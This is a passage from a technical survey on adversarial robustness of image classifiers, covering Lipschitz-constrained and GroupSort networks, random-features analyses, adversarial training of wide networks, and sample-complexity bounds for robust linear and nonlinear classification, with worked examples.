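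Anil and colleagues note that many practical tasks don't need this. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST with different Lipschitz limits and measured how often each unit was active. Without a limit, almost no units were active on more than 40% of the training images. Tighter limits made units active more often, and in the most extreme case about 10% of units were active on every image, so they did no nonlinear processing. The other 90% could still make the network nonlinear. A network with a Lipschitz limit of 10 reached a slope of only about 8.

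### Activations that sort

The theorem covers only activations that are applied to each unit separately. Anil and colleagues replace them with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shortens the gradient. A network that combines GroupSort with weight matrices whose singular values are all 1 can keep the full slope and still be nonlinear.

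With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and turns a pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). A network can use it to compute |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the network reaches the best possible certificates on the three-point example.

In a harder test, networks had to approximate cones of slope 1 in many dimensions. A perfect approximation scores 1. FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group.

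| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra depth helped the ReLU networks only slightly. Anil and colleagues also prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, for any ℓp distance. Their proof uses a different limit on the weights, and they left the spectral-norm case open.

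The paper's MNIST robustness experiments use ℓ∞ distances, and MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. The printed certificate condition, which requires a gap between scores of more than Kε/2, is too weak. In a K-Lipschitz network, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise one score by Kε and lower another by Kε, so the gap must exceed 2Kε.

Later papers describe other ways around the theorem. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes Householder activations, which include MaxMin as a special case. They leave vectors on one side of a hyperplane unchanged and reflect those on the other side across it. A residual layer, which adds its input to its output, can avoid the theorem while still using ReLU, because x − 2max(x, 0) equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks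 with ReLU activations can approximate every scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz function. For ordinary layers, a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still gives preserving the length of the gradient as the condition for expressiveness.

Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks are expressive enough to fit their training images robustly. On new images, the amount of training data mattered most for robust accuracy.

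### Random features that act as noise

In a random-features model, the hidden weights w₁, …, w_N of a two-layer network keep their random starting values, and training changes only the output weights θ₁, …, θ_N. The model is nonlinear in x. Yet if the number of features N and the number of examples n both grow in proportion to the dimension d, its training and test errors approach those of a linear model with noisy inputs. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, prove this for ordinary training by replacing each feature σ(w·x) with

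μ₀ + μ₁ w·x + μ₂u

Here u is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each feature and example. For a standard normal z, μ₀ is the average of σ(z), μ₁ is the average of zσ(z), and μ₂² is the variance of σ(z) that remains after removing the linear part. For the ReLU, μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so the linear part makes up 73% of a feature's variance.

The replacement works because random weight vectors are almost orthogonal in high dimensions. The linear parts of two features have a correlation of order 1/√d, while the correlation between their remaining nonlinear parts is only about 1/d, so each nonlinear part looks like separate noise. By a central limit theorem, the network's sum over many features is close to Gaussian if no single output weight dominates. The errors then depend only on the features' means and covariances, which match those of the replacement.

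The equivalence applies to errors averaged over many inputs. The part of the network that it treats as noise is a fixed function of x, so the same input always produces the same value, and the network's decision boundary need not be flat.

Hu and Lu assume Gaussian inputs and a smooth, odd activation such as tanh. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the errors also nearly matched for ReLU.

How n and N grow relative to d matters as much as how large they are. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which n and N grow like d², which gives them enough features and examples to learn quadratic functions of the input. In this setting, if the label depends on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian replacement predicts the wrong errors whenever the training or test loss is not quadratic, for example when the loss is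 the number of misclassified examples. Adding a few non-Gaussian features to the replacement restores correct predictions.

Two classes of CIFAR-10 have 10,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input values each (d), so n is about 3.3 times d and far below d², which is about 9.4 million. This puts n in the range where the linear replacement works for Gaussian vectors, but photographs are not Gaussian, so the result may not apply to them.

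### Adversarial training with random features

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) extends the equivalence to ReLU features and an ℓ2 adversary. The task is regression with squared-error loss. Each target y is β·x plus noise of variance τ², where x is standard Gaussian and β has length 1. As before, N, n and d grow in fixed proportion.

A perturbation of fixed length switches very few units on or off in high dimensions, so the network is locally linear. The worst error in a ball is approximately

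|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖₂

The gradient has nearly the same length G at almost every data point. To calculate it, let v = ½(θ₁w₁ + … + θ_N w_N) be the weights of the linear part. About half of the units are active at any input, and the gradient is the sum of θ_j w_j over those units. Its average is v, and the random choice of active units adds a part of squared length about ¼‖θ‖₂². The robust error, here the average worst squared error, has the same form as in Sabelli's linear regression:

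M² + 1.6εMG + ε²G²

with

M² = τ² + ‖v − β‖₂² + 0.09‖θ‖₂²

G² = ‖v‖₂² + 0.25‖θ‖₂²

The formula for a linear model with weights v is the same but without the terms in ‖θ‖₂, so the linear model is at least as robust as the network. The network's nonlinear part carries no information about the target here, but it adds noise to the predictions and gives the adversary a larger gradient to exploit. This result depends on the target being linear.

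Greater width usually made robustness worse. Without an adversary, the test error peaks when the width N equals n and is lowest at infinite width. With n = 3d, no noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite width above n and rises beyond it. For radii of 1 or more, the trained network has a higher error at every width than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1 + τ². In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, gradient descent closely matched these curves.

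A radius of 1 is severe in this problem. Even with no noise and full knowledge of β, the best linear model reduces the robust error only from 1 to about 0.9.

The formulas also suggest why very wide networks do badly. If N is much larger than n, the noise parts of the features alone can fit every training target, with a gradient of length about 1.7√(n/N) times the typical size of a target. This length tends to zero as N grows, whereas learning β requires a gradient of length 1. Adversarial training penalises long gradients, so it favours memorising the targets over learning β. The linear part v then shrinks towards zero, and the network's predictions on new inputs are close to zero. This fits the curves for large radii, which fall after their peak but stay above 1 + τ².

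### Wide networks near their starting weights

Training can also change the hidden weights, but in a sufficiently wide network each of them needs to move only slightly. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units in which only the hidden weights change. Let w_r⁰ be the starting weights of unit r, and let s_r(x) be 1 if that unit was active at x before training and 0 otherwise. For large m, the network is close to

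g(x) = a₁s₁(x)(w₁ − w₁⁰)·x + … + a_m s_m(x)(w_m − w_m⁰)·x

This function is linear in the weights w_r, which makes training much easier to analyse, but it is not linear in x because the switches s_r(x) change between regions of the input space. The network is therefore a linear model on fixed nonlinear features, and its decision boundary need not be a hyperplane.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can fit perturbation balls with any labels. They assume that all inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate of ½, that the adversary preserves both properties, and that any two data points are at least δ apart, with δ > 2ε. If the width is at least a certain polynomial in d and (n/L)^(1/γ), where L is the target loss and γ = δ(δ − 2ε), adversarial training reaches a robust training loss of at most L with high probability. The number of steps is polynomial in (n/L)^(1/γ).

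The proof has three steps:

- The network stays close to g at every possible input, including all perturbed ones.
- Since g is linear in the weights, the loss is convex in them up to a small error. Gradient descent then does almost as well on average as the best fixed weights near the start, whichever perturbations the adversary chooses.
- Some weights near the start are robust. They approximate a sum of bumps, y₁q(x₁·x) + … + y_n q(x_n·x), where the polynomial q is close to 1 on a point's own ball and close to 0 on all the others.

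γ matters in the third step. For unit vectors, the inner product with x_i is at least 1 − ε²/2 in the ball around x_i and at most 1 − (δ − ε)²/2 in every other ball. q must fall from 1 to 0 between these two values, which are γ/2 apart. A narrower gap requires a higher-degree polynomial and a wider network.

For example, let s = √3/2, with + points at (s, 0, ½) and (−s, 0, ½) and − points at (0, s, ½) and (0, −s, ½). Both classes have the average (0, 0, ½), so no hyperplane separates even the unperturbed points. The closest points are 1.22 apart, so the theorem applies at every radius below 0.61. With a loss such as |f(x) − y|, a misclassified point has a loss of at least 1. Once the average worst-case loss over the four balls is below 1/4, the network therefore classifies all of them correctly, which no linear classifier can do.

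The required width can be enormous. At ε = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7 in this example, but it would be 50 if the closest points were only 0.2 apart. The guarantee covers the training-set loss of the best weights found during training, under the attack used in training, which may not be the strongest attack.

### Separable perturbations without separable balls

Near the start of training, the perturbations can be linearly separable even when the data are not. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) take one gradient step from each data point to raise the loss, then give the perturbation vector alone the data point's label. They prove that for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, a hyperplane through the origin separates these labelled vectors with high probability.

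The average gradient v from the random-features calculation causes this. With the weights in this theorem, v and the random part of the gradient have about equal length, so every gradient makes an angle of about 45 degrees with v. An attack lowers the output on + points and raises it on − points, so the perturbations of + points all have a component along −v, and those of − points all have a component along v.

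This holds for any labels, even random ones, because the attacker uses the label to choose the direction. It can hold even when there are far more points than dimensions, because the probability of failure falls exponentially with both the dimension and the width. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also prove a version for trained networks whose weights remain close to their starting values.

Separating the perturbation vectors is much easier than separating the balls. The paper separates the perturbed data points x + r only when the dimension is much larger than the number of points. It uses a hyperplane that passes through every unperturbed point x, and so cuts every ball in half. The score is zero at x, so r alone determines the score at x + r. The point x − r lies in the same ball but has the opposite score, so it is misclassified.

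In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, linear classifiers trained on the perturbations of training images also worked well on the perturbations of test images. With larger learning rates, other attacks or adversarially trained networks, the perturbations were no longer perfectly separable, but they were still much easier to classify linearly than the original images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that this could interfere with adversarial training, since a network could learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the image.

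## When must a robust classifier be nonlinear?

A classifier that is correct on every perturbation ball must be nonlinear when the radius ε is at least the ℓp margin but less than half the smallest distance between the classes. The required boundary may be too complicated for a network of practical size, and training may produce a simpler one.

### Small networks under strong attack

Mądry and colleagues used their picture of a line cutting through the squares around the points to argue that robustness requires capacity, meaning a network large enough to represent a complicated boundary.

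They tested the idea on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 hidden units, and they repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every input, and larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. An MNIST network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

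The collapse shows that adversarial training failed in small networks, but not that small networks could do no better. Even a linear model can collapse when a good linear classifier exists. Take two classes of equal size, and let m be half the difference between their means. For small weights w, the average adversarial logistic loss is about

ln 2 − ½(w·m − ε‖w‖q)

By Hölder's inequality, w·m is at most ‖m‖p‖w‖q. If ε is at least ‖m‖p, no small step away from zero weights lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no large step does either.

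Suppose nine + points lie at 1 on a line and a tenth lies at −4, and the − points are their mirror images about 0. Then m = 0.5, so adversarial training at ε = 0.6 ends at zero weights. Ordinary training finds the threshold at 0, which classifies 90% of the balls of this radius correctly. Adversarial training collapses because the logistic loss gives heavy weight to the two distant points on the wrong side of the threshold.

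### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues give an explicit formula for the robust classifier in their theorem on r-separated data. For two classes it is the sign of

f(x) = [dist(x, − class) − dist(x, + class)] / 2r

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest member of the class. The proof has two steps:

- At a + point, the distance to the + class is zero and the distance to the − class is at least 2r, so f is at least 1.
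- Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r. For any t below r, f therefore stays positive.

The same steps work for − points with the signs reversed. At a radius of exactly r, two balls with opposite labels can share a point, and then no classifier is correct on both balls. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the nearest class.

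Yang and colleagues then measured the separation of four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled to 0–1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. Each value in the last column is half the value in the third.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Training balls disjoint up to |
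|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, because one image appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. In all four datasets, the balls are disjoint at the usual radius. On MNIST they are disjoint even at a radius of 0.3, so overlapping balls did not cause the small networks to collapse.

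These measurements cover only the images in the datasets, whereas the theorem depends on the distance to every image that could belong to a class. The nearest-neighbour rule is a classifier built from the training images alone, and it gives each input the label of the closest training image. Suppose a test image is at distance a from the nearest training image of its own class and b from the nearest one of any other class. The rule then correctly classifies every input less than (b − a)/2 from the test image. On CIFAR-10, b is at least 0.22, but the table gives no upper bound on a. If a is larger than b, the rule misclassifies the test image even without an attack.

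Yang and colleagues conclude that robust and accurate classifiers probably exist for these datasets and that current training methods fail to find them. The robust training methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

### The nearest-neighbour boundary

Many boundaries separate the balls when the radii are small, but fewer do as the balls grow. The nearest-neighbour boundary still separates all the balls when each radius is half the distance from the ball's centre to the nearest point of the other class. At these radii, if two points from different classes are each other's nearest point in the opposite class, their ℓ2 balls touch at the midpoint between them, and every boundary that separates the balls must pass through that midpoint.

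In the ℓ2 norm, this boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two points of opposite classes. In the earlier example with − points at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and a + point at (0, 0.2), the pieces lie on two almost vertical lines near x₁ = −5 and x₁ = 5, which meet about 250 units below the points. The boundary is a single hyperplane only in special cases, such as when the two classes are mirror images across it, because the midpoints between opposite pairs do not generally lie on one hyperplane.

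The margin condition determines whether a hyperplane can separate the perturbation balls. A bent nearest-neighbour boundary does not prove that a robust classifier must be nonlinear. In the ℓ∞ norm, this boundary can bend even for two points. With the − point at (0, 0) and the + point at (2, 1), it runs vertically from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and turns by 45 degrees at each end. The straight line x₁ = 1 also separates the squares around the two points at every radius below 1.

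### Accurate linear classifiers that cannot be robust

A classifier based on distances to stored examples can be very complicated, but a much simpler nonlinear rule is sometimes enough. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with n features, each of which independently equals the label y = ±1 with probability 51% and −y with probability 49%. The adversary can change each feature by at most ½ (an ℓ∞ limit).

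When n = 40,000, the labelled sum of the features has mean 800 and standard deviation 200, so the sign of the sum is right on 99.997% of inputs. Random noise of up to ½ in each feature hardly matters, because it mostly cancels out. But an adversary can lower every labelled feature by ½, which lowers the sum by 20,000 and makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

A nonlinear classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature to −1 or 1 before adding them. Perturbations smaller than 1 don't change the rounded features, so the classifier's robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy.

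| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| one feature | 51% | 51% |
| sum of 9 features | 52.5% | 10% |
| sum of 101 features | 58% | below 0.001% |
| sum of all 40,000 | 99.997% | practically 0% |
| sum of all 40,000 after rounding | 99.997% | 99.997% |

No other linear classifier does much better than the one that uses a single feature. A linear classifier with positive weights classifies a whole ball correctly only if the features that agree with the label have more than ¾ of the total weight.

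Draw two inputs jointly so that each feature agrees with the label in only the first input with probability 49%, in only the second with probability 49%, and in both with probability 2%. Each input then has the correct distribution. If the classifier is right on both balls, the features that agree in both inputs carry more than half of W. These features carry 2% of W on average, so by Markov's inequality they carry more than half at most 4% of the time. The probabilities of being right on the first ball and on the second therefore add up to at most 104%. Since the two are equal, the robust accuracy is at most 52%. The argument also works with negative weights and an offset.

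Nakkiran's own theorem gives a weaker limit, 89% at this radius, but it covers every radius between 0.02 and 1. (The paper prints 0.01 instead of 0.02 because of an error in the mean of a feature.) A second theorem shows that classifiers that add up a subset of the features with equal weights must approach 100% robust error as their standard error approaches zero. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict for these classifiers, although other classifiers can achieve both on the same data.

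The example relies on features that take only two values. MNIST comes close, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but colour photographs do not.

Nakkiran acknowledges that a robust classifier which only rounds its input is barely more complex than a linear one, and gives a second construction in which the gap in complexity is exponential. Each input consists of a random string z of n bits and one extra feature. The label is g(z), where g is a function with values 0 and 1, and the extra feature equals εg(z). Without an adversary, the extra feature reveals the label. An adversary of radius ε can erase this feature, and a robust classifier then has to compute g(z) from the bits. If g is hard enough, every algorithm that takes less than exponential time does little better than guessing. A randomly chosen g is hard enough, but Nakkiran considers such functions unlikely to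 appear in nature.

### How large must the network be?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network of moderate size can correctly classify all the balls around N training points in d dimensions. If the classes are r-separated and ε is below r/2, about Nd parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For two CIFAR-10 classes, Nd is about 31 million. They also prove that some datasets need at least the order of √(Nd) parameters, which is about 5,500 here.

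Classifying new examples robustly is much harder. Li, Jin and colleagues construct classes that are linearly separable and r-separated, yet every network with low robust error on the whole distribution has exponentially many parameters.

In two dimensions, the construction places K points in a row, with spacing 1/K of at least 2r. Each + point lies slightly above height ½ and each − point slightly below it, so a horizontal line separates the unperturbed classes. Since the offsets are smaller than ε, every ball contains the point at height ½ directly above or below its centre, and a robust classifier must give that point the ball's label. If the labels alternate, the classifier's output therefore changes sign at least K − 1 times along the line at height ½. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units changes slope at most m times along any line, so it changes sign at most m + 1 times. It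 therefore needs at least K − 2 hidden units to be robust.

In d dimensions, the row becomes a grid of K^(d−1) points, and any assignment of labels to the grid is possible. The networks that are robust for these assignments must together produce every labelling of the grid. The number of points that networks of a given size can label in every possible way is called their VC dimension, and it grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. For some labelling, the network must therefore have at least the order of

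(1/(2r))^((d−1)/6)

parameters. The proof allows for mistakes on a small constant share of the balls. It also applies to any other family of models whose VC dimension grows polynomially with the number of parameters.

With the separation and dimension of CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁵ parameters, ignoring constants. That figure does not apply to CIFAR-10, because the proof relies on labels with no pattern across the grid. Once the adversary hides the height of a point, nothing else in the input predicts its label, so a classifier must memorise the whole grid. But real image classes have shapes and textures that survive small perturbations. The theorem shows that guaranteeing a robust network of reasonable size requires some structure in the data beyond separation and linear separability.

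One candidate is the low dimension of image data. If the images lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface inside the pixel space, and the adversary must stay on that surface, Li, Jin and colleagues prove that the required network size is exponential in about k log d instead of d. They cite an estimate of roughly 10 dimensions for MNIST. Their matching lower bound is of order (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2), which is below 1 for MNIST's separation of 0.737, so it doesn't rule out even a very small network. Keeping the adversary on the surface is a strong assumption, since standard attacks change pixels freely.

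*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that if the perturbation balls around the training points are much harder to fit than the points themselves, robust accuracy on the whole distribution has an upper limit, which may be low.

### Inputs built from a few active features

Rounding also explains why linear models fail on more realistic data. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies sparse coding, a common model of images, text and speech in which each input combines a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns. A hidden vector z has d independent coordinates, of which about k are nonzero, with k below √d. The input is a rotated copy of z plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all of z's coordinates, with weights of similar size.

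A simplified version shows how this favours nonlinear classifiers. Let d = 10,000, let 99 coordinates be 0.1 or −0.1 and the rest zero, and let the label be the sign of the sum. By symmetry, the hyperplane with equal weights has the largest ℓ2 margin. If each weight is 1, the weight vector has length 100. The smallest possible sum is 0.1 in absolute value, so the margin is 0.1/100 = 0.001. The adversary's best attack changes all 10,000 coordinates slightly, including the 9,901 that are zero.

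A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −0.1, 0 or 0.1 ignores such changes. The adversary has to move at least one coordinate by 0.05 to have any effect, so the margin is 50 times as large. A few ReLU units per coordinate can approximate this rounding.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that an adversarially trained two-layer ReLU network reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy in their model. At the same radius, no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial reaches meaningful robust accuracy, even when the unperturbed data are linearly separable. Neither does the network's neural tangent kernel, the approximation that is linear in the weights and describes very wide networks near their initial weights. This is consistent with the earlier result that such wide networks can fit any disjoint balls, because that result concerns only the training set and allows enormous widths.

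The paper also explains that during ordinary training, each hidden unit learns a useful pattern plus a small multiple of an average over many patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. A clean input contains only a few patterns, so it barely correlates with the mixture. But an adversary can change the output of many units at once by adding a perturbation along the mixture. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the rest of each unit's weights nearly unchanged.

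Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-34 on clean images and then continuing with adversarial training. Most units kept nearly the same direction, yet robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while the lower bound on clean accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. They report that sparse coding describes real images only to some degree. The experiment supports their account of how adversarial training changes the weights, but it does not show that linear classifiers must fail on CIFAR-10.

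### When ordinary training averages the features

A network large enough to be robust may still not become robust through training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study data in k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal.

Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 100 tight clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, 50 in each class. The centres are about 141 apart, so ℓ2 balls around them stay disjoint up to a radius of about 71. The two class averages are only 20 apart, so by the convex-hull condition no hyperplane has a margin above 10. In general, with k clusters split equally between two classes, the linear margin is √(d/k), which shrinks as k grows.

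A two-layer ReLU network with one unit per cluster is far more robust. In Frei and colleagues' construction, the unit for the cluster with centre μ outputs φ(4μ·x/d − 2), where φ is the ReLU, and its output weight is the cluster's label. The unit outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at every other centre, where μ·x is zero. In the example, the network correctly classifies every point less than 50 from a centre, because a perturbation that short can neither turn off that centre's unit nor turn on another. For noisy test inputs, Frei and colleagues prove that the network is robust to perturbations of length up to √d/8 when d is sufficiently large.

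Ordinary training doesn't find this network. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, it converges to a stationary point of the margin problem described earlier. Frei and colleagues assume that each class has a fixed share of the clusters. They prove that, with high probability over the training data, the network at every such point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly but is vulnerable to a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k). The perturbation points along the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and every network that training could reach.

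The trained network is vulnerable because its units respond to many clusters, whereas each unit in the robust network responds to only one. Near any input, the trained network is sensitive to movement along the directions of all k cluster centres, as a linear classifier is, even though it need not be linear. Adding width does not help, since the theorem holds for any number of units. For tight clusters, the nearest-neighbour rule withstands much larger perturbations than the trained network.

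Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identify the trained network more exactly. They fix the output weights, start from small hidden weights and follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps. With high probability, every unit with a positive output weight ends up close to a multiple of the sum of the + centres, and every other unit close to the same multiple of the sum of the − centres. If S₊ and S₋ are the two sums, the network is approximately a multiple of

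φ(S₊·x) − φ(S₋·x)

This function has the same sign as (S₊ − S₋)·x wherever at least one of S₊·x and S₋·x is positive. The limiting network therefore makes the same predictions as a linear classifier near the data. With 100 clusters, its decision boundary is at distance 10 from each cluster centre, which is the largest margin a linear classifier can achieve.

Both theorems concern ordinary training. In the example, adversarial training at a radius of 30 could not reach zero loss with the averaged rule, because no linear rule is correct on all the balls. Neither paper proves that adversarial training would find the robust network instead.

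Frei and colleagues construct the robust network by hand and give no training method that reaches it. Li, Pan and colleagues use finer labels, training a network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, then subtracting the total probability of the − clusters from that of the + clusters. Each group of units now has to recognise one cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier is robust at a radius of order √d. The finer labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Some networks that predict every cluster correctly are still vulnerable at radius √(d/k), but gradient descent from small initial weights avoids them.

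Raw images do not fit the assumptions of either paper. Frei and colleagues' theorem requires the cosine of the angle between any two cluster centres to be below about 1/(10k), which is 0.01 for k = 10 clusters. Pixel values are never negative, so the cosine between the average images of two classes is typically large and positive. Li, Pan and colleagues require exactly orthogonal centres and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters.

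The averaging seems to need much less. With 1,000 examples from ten synthetic clusters in 3,072 dimensions, Li, Pan and colleagues still found averaged weights after training on two labels and separate weights after training on ten labels. They saw the same contrast on CIFAR-10 when they merged the ten classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 on its learned features.

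They also trained complete ResNet-18 networks without an adversary, on MNIST digits grouped into odd and even and on the two CIFAR-10 groups. On both datasets, networks trained on all ten labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained on the two merged labels. The finer labels were available only because the experimenters had merged known classes. For a task without recorded subclasses, someone would first have to identify the clusters.

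## How much data does robust linear learning need, and can a network need less?

Learning a robust hyperplane can take about d times as many examples as learning an accurate one, where d is the number of input dimensions. Robust learning does not need these extra examples if there is a gap between the perturbation balls of the two classes. When the classes are Gaussian, a network needs the extra examples just as a linear classifier does. But when every feature takes only two values, a network that rounds its inputs can be robust after training on a single example.

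All of these results concern robust error on new examples from the same source as the n training examples.

### Separable balls with no room to spare

Without an adversary, the number of examples needed depends on ρ, the ℓ2 diameter of the data divided by their ℓ2 margin. The maximum-margin hyperplane trained on n examples has an expected error of order ρ²/n, regardless of the dimension.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, prove that robust error can depend on the dimension even when ρ is small. For every ℓp attack with p > 1, they construct distributions on which some hyperplane separates all the balls and ρ is at most about 31, yet the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given robust error therefore grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

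The data lie on d parallel line segments. The lower part of each segment belongs to the − class and the upper part to the + class, with an empty gap between them. The gaps are at slightly different heights, and the learner isn't given these heights. Each gap is just wide enough for a hyperplane through the middle of all the gaps to stay ε away from the data. No other hyperplane is correct on every ball, so a robust learner has to find the middle of every gap. For accuracy alone, the hyperplane only has to pass somewhere through each gap, which takes up about 44% of its segment.

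With n examples, each segment gets about n/d of them. The examples closest to a gap are typically about d/n of the segment's length away from it, so the learner misplaces the gap by about that much. The hyperplane is then not robust on a similar fraction of the segment.

The theorem is stated for every learner, but the proof assumes that the learner outputs a linear classifier. But a curved boundary would have little advantage on these data. The two ends of each gap are only slightly more than 2ε apart, so any robust boundary has to cross each segment almost exactly at the middle of its gap.

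### What extra margin buys

The bound does not depend on the dimension if some hyperplane is at an ℓ2 distance of at least γ from the balls themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this for any ℓp attack, using the same kind of ball-by-ball learner as Charles and colleagues and passing through the training examples once.

If every perturbed input has ℓ2 norm at most R and the hyperplane passes through the origin, the learner makes at most (R/γ)² updates, by the earlier argument.

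A second step turns this count into a bound on new examples. Suppose the learner stops after a random number of examples, between 0 and n. The next example is new to the classifier, and the classifier fails on its ball only if that example would trigger an update. In a sequence of n + 1 examples, at most (R/γ)² trigger one, so the expected robust error is at most

R² / (γ²(n + 1))

Take inputs of length at most 1 with an ℓ2 margin of 0.2. At ε = 0.1, R is 1.1 and γ is 0.1, so about 12,100 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1% in any number of dimensions. At ε = 0.19, γ is 0.01, and the same guarantee takes about 1.4 million examples.

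When perturbations are limited in ℓ∞ norm, R can grow with the dimension d, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at ℓ2 distance ε√d from its centre.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed version of the input. The margin between the transformed balls determines the error, so a nonlinear classifier can need fewer examples if its features move the balls further apart. Finding the worst point of a ball is harder for these classifiers because the problem generally has no closed-form solution.

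### Two measures of complexity

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) found that the adversary does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which stays at d + 1, so worst-case guarantees based on VC dimension are essentially the same with and without an adversary. This is consistent with the d/n lower bound, because these guarantees grow with d even in ordinary learning. A large margin normally allows a much better guarantee, but the adversary removes that advantage in the construction with the segments.

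Rademacher complexity is a measure that does take the size of the weights into account. It is the average of how well the scores of the best-fitting classifier in a class can match random ±1 labels, and it limits the gap between training loss and test loss. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculate how much an ℓ∞ adversary adds to it when some norm of the weights is at most W:

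| Norm of the weights | Added complexity, at most | Dimension factor at d = 3072 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | εW/√n | 1 |
| ℓ2 | εW√d/√n | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | εWd/√n | 3,072 |

The dimension factor appears because the adversary's shift, ε‖w‖₁, can be as large as εW√d for weights of ℓ2 length W. The shift is the same for every example, so it can fit the random +1 and −1 labels only to the extent that one sign outnumbers the other, which is by about √n among n labels.

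Under an ℓ2 limit, cancelling the factor of 55 takes 3,072 times as many examples. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant, so the dimension factor is not due to a loose proof. But the factor describes a whole class of classifiers, and training may find one that generalises better than the class as a whole.

The dimension factor remains when a ReLU network replaces the linear classifier. If the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is bounded, the adversarial complexity is still at least of order ε√(d/n). For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues limit the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights and obtain a bound that depends only logarithmically on dimension. In experiments on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test error.

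### Gaussian classes: every learner needs more data

These complexity measures don't settle whether a better learner could need less data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) answer this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ and an ℓ∞ adversary. A learner that knew θ could use the optimal robust hyperplane, so the only difficulty is estimating θ from examples.

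If θ has length √d and the standard deviation σ of each coordinate is a small multiple of d^(1/4), a single example (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, with weights w = yx.

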